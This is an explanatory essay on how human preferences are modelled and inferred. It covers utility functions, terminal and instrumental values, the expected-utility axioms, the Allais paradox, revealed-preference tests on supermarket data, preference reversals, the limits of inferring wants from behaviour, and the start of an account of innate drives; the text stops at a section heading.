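# What people value, how they choose and what they say they want

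## Utility functions, terminal values and stated preferences

Economists study human preferences mostly by looking at what people buy and choose, while psychologists use experiments and questionnaires. Philosophers ask what a preference is and whether some preferences are unreasonable. A person's choices, values and stated wants often agree. When they don't, it is unclear which should count as the real preference, and much research examines how much they differ and why.

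Suppose Anna needs a family car and tells a colleague that fuel economy matters most to her. The dealer has two cars in her price range: a small hatchback that uses little petrol, and an estate that uses more but looks better and rides more comfortably. She buys the estate. If the colleague then asked why she wanted a car at all, she would probably talk about getting her children to school safely and taking them to see their grandparents. Anna said she cared most about economy but chose the less economical car, and we learn little from either about what she ultimately cares about.

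### The basic terms

An outcome is a way things could turn out, such as Anna owning the estate car and paying more for fuel. A preference is a comparison between two outcomes, in which Anna prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. Her preferences form a ranking only if she can compare every pair of outcomes (completeness) and her comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). These are two of the axioms, or consistency rules, that choices must obey for a utility function to describe them. Even these two are contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that whether it is reasonable to demand completeness depends on what sort of options are being compared and on what one takes a preference to be.

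A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When nothing is uncertain, only the order of the numbers matters. Suppose Anna likes the estate car best, then the hatchback, then keeping her old car. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 describe that ranking, and so do 10, 2 and 0. But the two sets can imply different choices when chance is involved. If Anna can have either the hatchback for certain or a coin toss between the estate and the old car, the coin toss is worth 5 on average under both sets. She should choose the hatchback if its utility is 9 and the coin toss if it is 2. The relative sizes of the gaps now describe her preferences too, although the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

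A utility weight is how much one consideration counts in a person's choices relative to the others. Abhishek Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, recalls using a car magazine's decision tool in middle school to help choose the family's first car. The magazine scored each model on things like fuel efficiency, comfort and looks. Readers supplied their own weights, multiplied, added up, and the car with the highest total won. With made-up scores for Anna's two cars, the sum goes like this:

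| | Hatchback | Estate |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | 9 | 5 |
| Comfort | 5 | 8 |
| Looks | 4 | 8 |
| Total, with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Total, with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 5.8 | 7.1 |

The first set of weights fits what Anna told her colleague, and it picks the hatchback. The second set fits what she did.

Her remark to the colleague is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want or would choose. Her purchase supports a revealed preference, which is what an observer infers from a person's choices. If comfort and looks count equally for Anna, buying the estate shows only that her weight on economy is below about 0.47, a condition that many sets of weights meet. An economist who watched her choose among dozens of cars could narrow the range with a statistical model, and the resulting estimate is called a fitted weight. Her choice also depends on her beliefs.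 Anna may care about petrol exactly as much as she says but have misread the brochure and thought the two cars used about the same amount. In that case, her purchase reflects the misreading and gives no new evidence about her weights.

She may instead have done nothing like the sum and bought the estate car because her last car was the same make and never broke down. That would be a heuristic, a decision shortcut that ignores some of the relevant information. The dealer couldn't tell from her choice whether she had used a shortcut or weighed everything.

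### Means, ends and a four-part decision system

Anna wants good fuel economy because it saves money, which she wants for other things. Fuel economy is therefore an instrumental value, something wanted because it leads to something else. Her children's safety is a better candidate for a terminal value, something wanted for its own sake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, formalizes the distinction in the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He begins with somebody who wants chocolate, and therefore wants to drive to the supermarket, and therefore wants the car keys. Then the person hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, no longer wants the drive or the keys, and orders a chocolate pizza. People make this kind of adjustment without effort, but Yudkowsky thinks they get confused when they talk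 about goals in the abstract, partly because English uses "want" for both ends and means, as in "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin".

A verbal definition goes some way. The wish to give penicillin depends on what one expects penicillin to do, while the wish to save the sister does not depend on anything further. But suppose that saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Nobody would go ahead, so the wish to save her apparently depends on consequences as well, and yet it would be odd to conclude that her life was only ever a means. To get round this, Yudkowsky drops English and describes an ideal decision system with four parts:

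- a set of possible outcomes;
- a set of available actions;
- a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the probability of each outcome if the person takes a given action.

The system scores an action by multiplying the utility of every outcome by its probability given that action, and adding up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

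It then takes the action with the highest score, or expected utility. Suppose the sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, and she has an 80 per cent chance of living with penicillin and a 40 per cent chance without it. Giving the drug scores 0.8 and withholding it scores 0.4, so the system gives the drug. Now suppose the decider comes to believe that penicillin makes pneumonia worse and cuts her chances to 10 per cent. The scores become 0.1 and 0.4, so the system withholds the drug, although the utility function has not changed. In the black hole case, the system treats "sister recovers, then the Earth is destroyed" as one outcome with one very low utility, so the puzzle about whether her life is a terminal value does not come up.

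Terminal values correspond to the utility function. Instrumental values are not among the four parts, because actions lead directly to outcomes. They appear only when intermediate steps are added. If some state B regularly leads to a wanted state C, however B comes about, a planner can save effort by aiming at B and then looking for an action that produces it. B's value lies entirely in the probability function, which represents beliefs about what leads to what. This is why Yudkowsky treats terminal and instrumental values as different types, like two types of number in a programming language that cannot be converted into each other. A change of factual belief can eliminate an instrumental value but should have no effect on a terminal one. An instrumental value also holds only as long as the regularity behind it does. For example, someone who wants to drive to the supermarket wants to get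 into the car, but not by ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

Distinguishing the utility of outcomes from the expected utility of actions also helps answer a familiar argument for universal selfishness. A philosopher claims that a mother who seems to care about her son's welfare really cares about her own belief that he is doing well. If so, she should be indifferent between a future in which he thrives and one in which she wrongly believes that he does. It would also be hard to explain why she would die pushing him out of the path of a truck. If the philosopher replies that she did it because the choice felt important to her, he is describing the expected utility of her action rather than the utility she assigns to outcomes. Every decision happens in the head of the person making it, so hers can still be about her son.

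The formal system does not describe how people compute, and Yudkowsky concedes that it would be hopelessly inefficient in practice. It counts a plan of several steps as one action, so the number of possible plans explodes. Ten options at each of twenty steps make 10^20 plans, and any real decision-maker needs shortcuts. He also does not think that the brain keeps terminal and instrumental values apart. A belief that guns should be banned and a belief that lives should be saved do not feel like different kinds of belief, in the way that seeing feels different from hearing. A person who wants a ban in order to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that less crime is itself only a means to longer and happier lives. An opponent may share that aim but expect a ban to increase crime, and perhaps also value freedom, either for itself or for what it brings. People can separate the two kinds of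 value by asking whether they would still want a thing if it stopped leading to the next thing, though Yudkowsky calls that procedure error-prone. His picture of the brain is an informed guess, and the essay gives no experimental evidence for it, but the formal distinction does not depend on it.

Psychologists use "terminal" and "instrumental" differently. In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), Milton Rokeach called desirable end-states of life terminal values, such as freedom, family security and a world at peace. His instrumental values were desirable ways of behaving, such as being honest, ambitious or polite. In his questionnaire, the Rokeach Value Survey, people rank eighteen of each by importance as guiding principles in their lives. Because people rank their own values, their answers are in the first instance stated preferences. Someone who is honest even when honesty gains nothing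 holds an instrumental value in Rokeach's sense and a terminal value in Yudkowsky's. The words have Yudkowsky's sense from here on, except where the subject is research in Rokeach's tradition.

### Three meanings of "utility function"

The phrase "utility function" has at least three meanings, and people who argue about whether humans have one often mean different things by it.

A utility function can be a summary of choices. An economist assigns a number to each of Anna's options so that she behaves as if she were maximising that number. The numbers can describe her choices accurately without showing what went on in her head, just as a family's spending shares for the year describe the family accurately even if nobody at home worked them out.

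Utility can also mean a signal that the brain computes, which represents how good each option is and drives the choice between them. The claim that a person's brain computes such a signal is about mechanism, so it could be false even if their choices are perfectly orderly, because a set of habits could have produced those choices.

Utility can also mean everything a person ultimately cares about. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a long dispute between economists and philosophers stems largely from the difference between this meaning and the one economists use. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they define utility over material goods and ignore how a person got them. Philosophers want a general theory of how to promote one's goals, whatever those are, so they include politeness, fairness,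 regret and anything else that matters to the person.

Schwarz borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, the guest takes the medium one. Without the large slice, the guest takes the small one, because the medium slice is now the biggest. If outcomes are just slices of cake, the guest prefers medium to small and also small to medium, which no utility function can describe. The contradiction disappears if outcomes also include whether the guest takes the biggest slice in front of everyone.

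Schwarz accepts that the broad meaning of utility can be made to fit any behaviour, since one can always imagine a person whose only goal is to behave in just that way. So we can't predict which car Anna will buy just from knowing that she maximises her utility in this sense. Some philosophers have tried to limit how outcomes can be distinguished. John Broome, for example, proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Schwarz replies that a person may have an irrational preference, pay to satisfy it, and be acting exactly as that preference requires. He thinks it is better to criticise the desire than to adopt a definition that rules it out. That seems right about rationality, but the problem remains for anyone who wants to test claims about human behaviour, because descriptions of outcomes that can be changed after the event can be made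 to fit any result.

Mixing up the meanings makes the evidence harder to interpret. *Utility functions*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, says they do not work very well for individual humans and gives several reasons. One is that human drives are not coherent, which, if true, counts against a tidy summary of choices. Another is that people seem to assess gains and losses separately, and adding the two together predicts their behaviour badly. That is mainly a problem for the idea of a single quantity in the brain. A third is that even enthusiasts have trouble working out their own utility functions. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because Anna may still care about things she cannot write down.

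### The layered account

The layered account is one answer to how inborn drives, values, shortcuts and words might fit together in one person. A commenter sketched it in an online discussion of utility functions and offered no data, but it makes a definite claim at each step.

On this account, a newborn has likes and dislikes, a few social instincts, and perhaps some feeling for fairness and status that appears later in childhood. Nobody is born with a rule against theft, which requires some idea of other minds, property and fairness. As people grow up, they absorb terminal values and their weights from the surrounding culture, and these make up a personal utility function. The weights are non-linear, which most naturally means that the value of a little more of something depends on how much of it there already is. For Anna, going from no back seat to a cramped one matters more than going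 from a roomy one to a roomier one, so a constant multiplier like the 0.3 in the table is too simple.

Because the person has to make choices every day, they also develop heuristics that serve the utility function, and these are the actual reasons for most of what they do. (The commenter uses "heuristics" loosely, to include terminal and instrumental values as well as shortcuts.) The person is only slightly aware of these heuristics and, when asked, puts part of that awareness into words, which are the stated preferences. The commenter thinks reflection can correct the words and the shortcuts without changing the weights.

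The account puts Anna's affection for her children near the bottom, along with any pleasure she takes in comfort and in looking well off. Her upbringing gave her the belief that waste is wrong and some idea of what a respectable family drives. She chose the car out of loyalty to its make, but when the colleague asked, she said, "Fuel economy matters most."

The story is plausible, but any link in it could be wrong while the others hold. Children may be born with more than a few social instincts. Culture may pass on norms, shared rules that people follow for approval, rather than terminal values; researchers could test this by checking whether people follow them when nobody is watching. If shortcuts serve an underlying utility function, choices made by shortcut should mostly match those that full weighing would have produced. Where they regularly differ, the shortcut is to some extent determining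 the choice in place of the utility function. If people have only thin awareness of their own weights, they will misreport them, which researchers can check by comparing reports with fitted weights. Putting that awareness into words may distort it further, since Anna was talking to a colleague and may have wanted to sound sensible.

The claim that a single utility function underlies all this is the hardest part to test. The commenter holds that only stated preferences can be inconsistent, not real ones. In this view, a person who feels torn has a positive term, a negative term and a large remainder they have not yet faced, and will feel less torn after working through the remainder. Others in the same discussion disagreed, and one reported preferences that break the usual axioms and have persisted through years of reflection. If every inconsistent choice is attributed to a faulty shortcut,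 and every inconsistent statement to poor self-knowledge, then no observation could count against the underlying function. The claim has content only if the weights can be estimated without assuming that they are consistent.

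## Inferring a utility function from choices

Economists usually estimate a person's utility weights from the person's choices. This requires that the choices be orderly enough for some utility function to describe them, and that the observer can distinguish what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. The mathematical standard for "orderly enough" has been clear since the middle of the last century, but real choices meet it only roughly. Observers also cannot separate wants from mistakes using behaviour alone.

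### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what conditions a person's preferences must meet for expected utility to describe them. They considered preferences between lotteries, options that yield different prizes with known chances. A guaranteed prize is a lottery too, with a chance of 1. The expected utility of a lottery L is the same sum as in Yudkowsky's decision system, with prizes as the outcomes: EU(L) = Σ p_k × u(O_k), where p_k is the chance of prize O_k.

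The theorem has four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries: the person can compare any two, and the comparisons never run in a circle. The other two deal with chance:

- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the person's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that they like exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if the person likes B at least as much as A, they like a lottery with some chance of B at least as much as the same lottery with A in B's place.

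A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that any other function whose expected value ranks the lotteries the same way has the form a × u + b, where a is greater than zero.

The theorem also suggests a way to measure utility. If Anna's old car has a utility of 0 and the estate a utility of 1, we can find the utility of the hatchback by offering her a choice between the hatchback for certain and a lottery between the other two. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives her a 75 per cent chance of the estate, the hatchback has a utility of 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 5 it would have a utility of 4, and the numbers would describe the same choices. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, the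 numbers don't allow comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can give identical answers to every question of this kind even if one is thrilled by the best option and the other merely finds it less bad than the rest.

The continuity axiom implies that people would accept some sufficiently small chance of death in return for $10. Many people would deny this, but they would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death. The independence axiom has caused more trouble, because many people violate it on purpose and see nothing wrong with doing so.

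### What the theorem leaves open

Representation theorems show that if Anna's preferences obey the axioms, an expected-utility formula fits them. It doesn't follow that she computes expected utilities, or that she should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* breaks the usual argument for expected utility into three premises, and the theorems prove only the second. The Rationality Condition is that the axioms are the right standards for rational preference. Representability is that expected utility can describe the preferences of anyone who meets them. The Reality Condition is that anyone it can describe this way really has those utilities and degrees of belief.

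The Reality Condition is doubtful because other formulas fit the same preferences. Say Anna gives each prize a score of e^u instead of u, raises each score to the power of the prize's probability, and multiplies the results. She will rank every lottery as an expected-utility maximiser would, since the product is e raised to the expected utility. But the hatchback's score is now about 65 per cent of the way from the old car's to the estate's, instead of 75 per cent. So even the relative sizes of the gaps depend on which rule the observer assumes she uses. If utility is supposed to be a signal in the brain, the observer cannot work out what that signal looks like from choices between lotteries.

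The best-known defence of the Rationality Condition is the money pump. Suppose a person likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, they should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. They now have A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle. Such arguments are often called coherence arguments, and some writers have concluded from them that any sufficiently capable agent, human or artificial, must act as if it maximised expected utility.

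Someone can break an axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without being bound to lose money. The theorem isn't about losses, so linking the two takes a separate argument with its own assumptions. That argument is weakest for completeness, the axiom that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose Anna cannot rank the estate against a long family holiday. She isn't indifferent, because if she were, adding £50 to the holiday budget would make her prefer the holiday, and it doesn't. Someone who starts her off with the holiday plus £50 might get her to swap it for the estate, and then swap the estate for the holiday alone, which leaves her £50 worse off. But her preferences don't compel her to make either trade. If she can see the offers coming, she can protect herself by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. Following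 this rule doesn't require her to act against any of her preferences, and she still has no complete ranking for a utility function to describe.

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a respectable counterexample even to transitivity. A man is attached to a machine with a dial from 0 to 1,000, and each setting delivers a slightly stronger electric shock than the last. He can turn the dial up but never down. He gets $10,000 for each step and can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so it seems reasonable to prefer each setting to the one before. At 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in agony, so it seems just as reasonable to prefer 0. A money pump shows that someone with preferences like these can lose money by accepting every offer as it comes, but not that the man has misjudged any single step.

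Economists who define preference as choice avoid the problem with completeness, because a person who has to choose will always choose something. But they may record a preference where there was none. If Anna picked the estate over the holiday because the dealer was about to close, they would put the estate higher in her ranking.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous case against independence in 1953. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

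| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A and prefer C to D. With A they would risk ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for sure, and the extra $100 isn't worth that risk. With either C or D they will probably win nothing, so they accept a slightly higher risk for the larger prize.

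No utility function for money allows both preferences. If B has a higher expected utility than A, then

u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400) + 0.01 × u($0)

and subtracting 0.66 × u($2,400) from both sides gives

0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0).

If C has a higher expected utility than D, then

0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.67 × u($0) > 0.34 × u($2,400) + 0.66 × u($0)

and subtracting 0.66 × u($0) gives

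0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0) > 0.34 × u($2,400).

The two results contradict each other, whatever utilities the person gives to the three sums. As the table shows, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever option the person takes within each pair, so by independence they should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

One way to reconcile the choices is to redescribe the outcomes, as Schwarz does with the polite guest and the cake. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than winning nothing when that was likely anyway. If those are different outcomes, the person is consistent. Many people may well see it this way, but an observer who has only their choices can't check. Some may instead have made a mistake, and some do change their answers when they see the conflict.

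### Revealed preference and supermarket data

Most purchases aren't lotteries, and economists have a test for them that needs no assumptions about risk. It dates to 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on purchases alone. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, they have revealed a preference for the first.

Suppose meat costs £2 a unit and vegetables £1, and Anna spends £10 on four units of meat and two of vegetables. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £10 on two units of meat and four of vegetables. Each week she could have bought the other week's bundle for £8, so her first choice reveals that she prefers the first bundle to the second, and her second choice reveals the opposite.

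The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out contradictions like this, including those that span a long chain of purchases. If a chain of choices ranks bundle X at least as high as bundle Y, the person must never buy Y when X would have cost strictly less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases passes this test if and only if some continuous utility function, in which more is always better, describes them all. Afriat later added the critical cost efficiency index, which scores how close purchases come to passing on a scale from 0 to 1. Anna scores 0.8, because her budget would have to shrink by a fifth before the contradiction disappeared.

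*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to the same people in two settings. The researchers recruited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China and had each of them make 22 decisions in an experiment. In each decision, the customer divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would count. The researchers also had each customer's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables for 2019 and 2020.

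| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Customers with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Simulated random choosers scoring above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| Customers more consistent than shuffled versions of their own choices | 77% | 23% |

Most people break the axiom somewhere, but the average violation is small, and people who chose at random would do far worse. The bottom row gives weaker support for utility maximisation. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets the same but shuffled the ways they had divided their money among the rounds or months, 10,000 times. They counted someone as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles scored higher than the real choices. Fewer than a quarter of supermarket customers passed. The test is hard for people with steady habits to pass, because shuffling months that are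 nearly alike changes very little. Even so, the result means that a score of 0.946 is weaker evidence of utility maximisation than it looks.

People who were consistent in the experiment were no more consistent than others in the supermarket, with a correlation close to zero on all four measures. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, consistency scores for decisions about risk, sharing money and buying food had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41 with each other. In the supermarket, customers' consistency in one period correlated with their consistency in another at only 0.11 to 0.19. So consistency is not a general trait of a person. Shopping also depends on season, promotions and the time of day, and tastes can change over two years. A family that goes off red meat in the second year may fail Afriat's test even if its choices within each year fit a utility function.

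A high score is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Geoffroy de Clippel and others that people whose choices are consistent with utility maximisation often follow simple rules that merely resemble it.

### Preference reversals and arbitrary prices

Afriat's test looks at one kind of decision at a time, but a more troubling problem appears when researchers ask about the same options in two ways. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets that had a high chance of a modest win with bets that had a lower chance of a larger one. Participants chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Across three experiments with 261 male undergraduates, people who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

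A choice between a 90 per cent chance of $4 and a 20 per cent chance of $20 illustrates the problem (the figures are hypothetical). Suppose someone chooses the $4 bet, but prices it at $3.50 and the $20 bet at $5. They prefer the $4 bet to the $20 bet, value the $20 bet the same as $5, prefer $5 to $3.50, and value $3.50 the same as the $4 bet. These preferences are circular, however the person feels about risk.

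Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to a difference between how people price bets and how they choose between them. A person naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it down for the chance of losing, usually not far enough. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize affects prices more than choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that "one need not call this behavior irrational", but they thought it cast doubt on expected utility as a description of how people decide.

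In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the same two psychologists showed that the effect extended beyond students to patrons of a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested it in 1979 with experiments designed to discredit it. Their participants also chose between two bets and put a cash value on each, and the reversals persisted.

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described what they called "coherent arbitrariness". They asked people to consider the last digits of their social security number as a price for various goods, such as wine and chocolate, and then to state the most they would pay. People with higher digits offered more. Chen and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that people are swayed by an arbitrary anchor but then respond consistently to changes in price, quantity and quality. Someone like this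 could score highly on a consistency test, but the utility function an economist fitted to their answers would still depend partly on those irrelevant digits.

### Constructed preferences and noisy ones

Results like these led Paul Slovic to argue, in *The construction of preference* (1995), that people often build their preferences while answering. He challenged procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking. He asked in what sense a person has a preference between two bets if they put a higher price on one but choose the other.

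The usual reply is that people have stable weights but apply them unreliably. Economists often model this by adding random error to each option's utility, and a common version gives the probability of choosing option X over option Y as

P(X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(X) − U(Y)) / s))

where s is the amount of noise. With the weights that fit her purchase, Anna's estate scored 7.1 and the hatchback 5.8. If s is 1, she picks the estate about 79 per cent of the time. On roughly one visit in five she would drive home in the hatchback, with exactly the same weights. Noise of this sort could explain many of the small violations in the supermarket data, and perhaps some of the Allais choices too.

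Random error is a weaker explanation when mistakes lean one way. If mistakes were random, people should overprice the safer bet as well as the long shot, but Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs of bets to produce one particular reversal, and they found it. A defender can answer that the errors are not symmetrical because there is more room to overprice a bet with a large prize. That may account for part of the effect, but it doesn't explain why people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay.

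Experiments with food allow a more direct check, because researchers can measure how much each quality counts both when people rate an item and when they choose. In *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, 77 per cent of choices agreed with the participants' overall ratings. Separate ratings of pleasure and nutrition predicted choices about as well as the overall ratings, and on the study's scales a difference in pleasure affected choices about six times as much as a difference in nutrition. The other 23 per cent of choices could be noise, or people may have weighed pleasure and nutrition differently when choosing than when rating.

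*Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions* (Lee and Hare, 2021) compared these explanations across six datasets on snack foods. It found that people reliably weighted a snack's qualities differently when judging it alone than when choosing between two. Models with fixed weights fitted people's choices, response times and confidence less well. Extra adjustable weights give a model an advantage in fit anyway, so the stronger evidence is that the fixed-weight models failed to reproduce basic patterns in the choices. At least for snacks, noise around one set of weights is not enough to explain how people choose.

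If people made up their preferences entirely on the spot, their ratings would not predict three-quarters of their choices, and the prices they give would not rise sensibly with quality. The evidence fits people having a fairly stable sense of what is better than what, with exact weights that depend on how the question is asked. In the layered account, a fitted weight therefore describes how a person answers a particular type of question.

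Fitted weights also depend on the utility formula the researcher assumes. In *Risk Aversion Reversals*, Sung and Wincelberg (2026) studied a broad class of noisy-choice models that includes the one above. They proved that, with the most widely used utility formulas, these models imply that a more risk-averse person will sometimes choose the riskier lottery more often than a less risk-averse person does. Part of the reason is that a strongly curved utility function can make the differences in utility between large prizes small relative to the noise, which pushes choices towards fifty-fifty. Setting a separate noise level for each person doesn't solve the problem. Some other families of utility function avoid it, but an economist who uses a standard one may misjudge which of two people is more risk-averse.

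### Separating wants from mistakes

All these models assume that people are at least trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They were thinking of machines that infer people's goals from their behavior, but their argument applies to human observers too.

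They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and blunder. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Here are three accounts of Anna's purchase:

| | Reward for estate | Reward for hatchback | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Buys estate |
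| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Buys estate |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Buys the estate regardless | Buys estate |

Anna's signing of the papers is consistent with three different descriptions of her. She could be rational and want the estate, which she gets. She could be anti-rational, hating the estate but reliably doing the opposite of what she wants. Or she could be indifferent and want nothing.

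Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the same construction works for everything she does, even if she is only partly rational. Any planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so every sensible account of a person has an opposite that predicts exactly the same behaviour. Any reward function remains possible even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

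The anti-rational Anna seems absurd, but preferring simpler explanations does not rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Running the planner on the reward produces the person's behaviour, so any such program already contains a description of that behaviour. No account can therefore be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone, and the three extreme accounts are hardly any longer. The indifferent one, for instance, is just a list of what the person does, with a reward of zero attached.

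A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify how far each bias extends, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, and their results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. The result about opposites doesn't need the conjecture. Turning an account into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple, and simplicity gives no basis for choosing between them.

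Their poker example is less outlandish than an anti-rational car buyer. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants his money and expects to win based on the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards, and wants to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two motives are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see the procedure in Alice's head might find out whether she was estimating odds or reading Bob's face, but would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

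People guess each other's wants all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, so researchers who infer preferences from imperfect choosers have to add them explicitly.

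The most common assumption is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones, as in the formula for Anna's two cars. This rules out both the anti-rational and indifferent accounts. It leads to wrong conclusions when people repeat the same mistake. Someone who resolves every Monday to save but spends the money every Friday will seem to value spending more highly with each week.

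Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman dealt with cases like this by building particular biases into the model, such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimating them together with the person's preferences. Their method can infer that the Friday spender really wants to save. But the same record would also fit a person whose tastes change at the weekend, so the researchers have to assume that the spending is a lapse. They also have to know which biases to look for.

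Later work that Armstrong and Mindermann describe tries to learn people's biases instead. One method starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit behaviour. Another trains the planner on cases where the researchers already know what the person wants, so any gap between wants and actions must come from the planner. The researchers can then apply what they learn to cases where the wants are unknown, but this works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both.

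Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on the obvious way to start such a method, asking someone what they want, because people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

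## Inborn drives and social instincts

Anyone who infers people's wants from their behaviour has to start with some idea of what people are likely to want, and human biology is the natural place to look for one. Babies like milk and dislike pain without being taught. In the layered account, these likes and dislikes, along with a few social instincts, underlie everything else a person values. But Anna was not born wanting an estate car, the respect of her colleagues or the safety of two particular children. It is not obvious how drives that existed long before cars led to those wants.

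### From reward to values

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, took up neuroscience to learn how an artificial intelligence might come to care about people. His *Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes innate drives, rewards and desires, which people tend to confuse in everyday talk about motivation. An innate drive is a circuit deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus or brainstem, that responds to things like hormones and simple sensory patterns. When the circuit fires, it produces a reward, which is a positive or negative signal inside the brain. Eating cheese causes several reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward in this sense. A desire is a learned idea that was active just before a reward arrived and now seems good in itself. His examples are world peace and a nap.

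Suppose Anna spent her childhood holidays dozing in the back of her grandparents' estate car, warm and well fed. She repeatedly enjoyed warmth, food and company in that car, and thirty years later she likes the look of estate cars without thinking of her grandparents. Her drives for warmth, food and company aren't about cars, so she learned this preference from experience. A cousin with the same drives who was sick on every journey could have learned to dislike estate cars.

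On this view, reward trains people's desires but is not itself what they desire. A mother who pushes her son out of the path of a truck wants him to live, and she is not aiming for the reward signals that once trained her to care about him. Her wish is a terminal value, but it is less permanent than the terminal values in Yudkowsky's ideal system. Byrnes thinks the brain keeps learning, and that a desire fades if it stops predicting reward.

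Byrnes also thinks people can get a reward just by thinking. If you only now realise that a puzzling remark someone important made an hour ago was a compliment, you feel the pleasure now. He uses the example of a large spider to explain why evolution might have built brains this way. Genes can specify a circuit that produces an unpleasant signal when a spider is in view, but they can't specify one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa. If the signal stopped whenever the spider was out of sight, people would learn to close their eyes to feel better. So the circuit has to respond to the thought of a spider as well as the sight of one.

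### How an inborn circuit could recognise an insult

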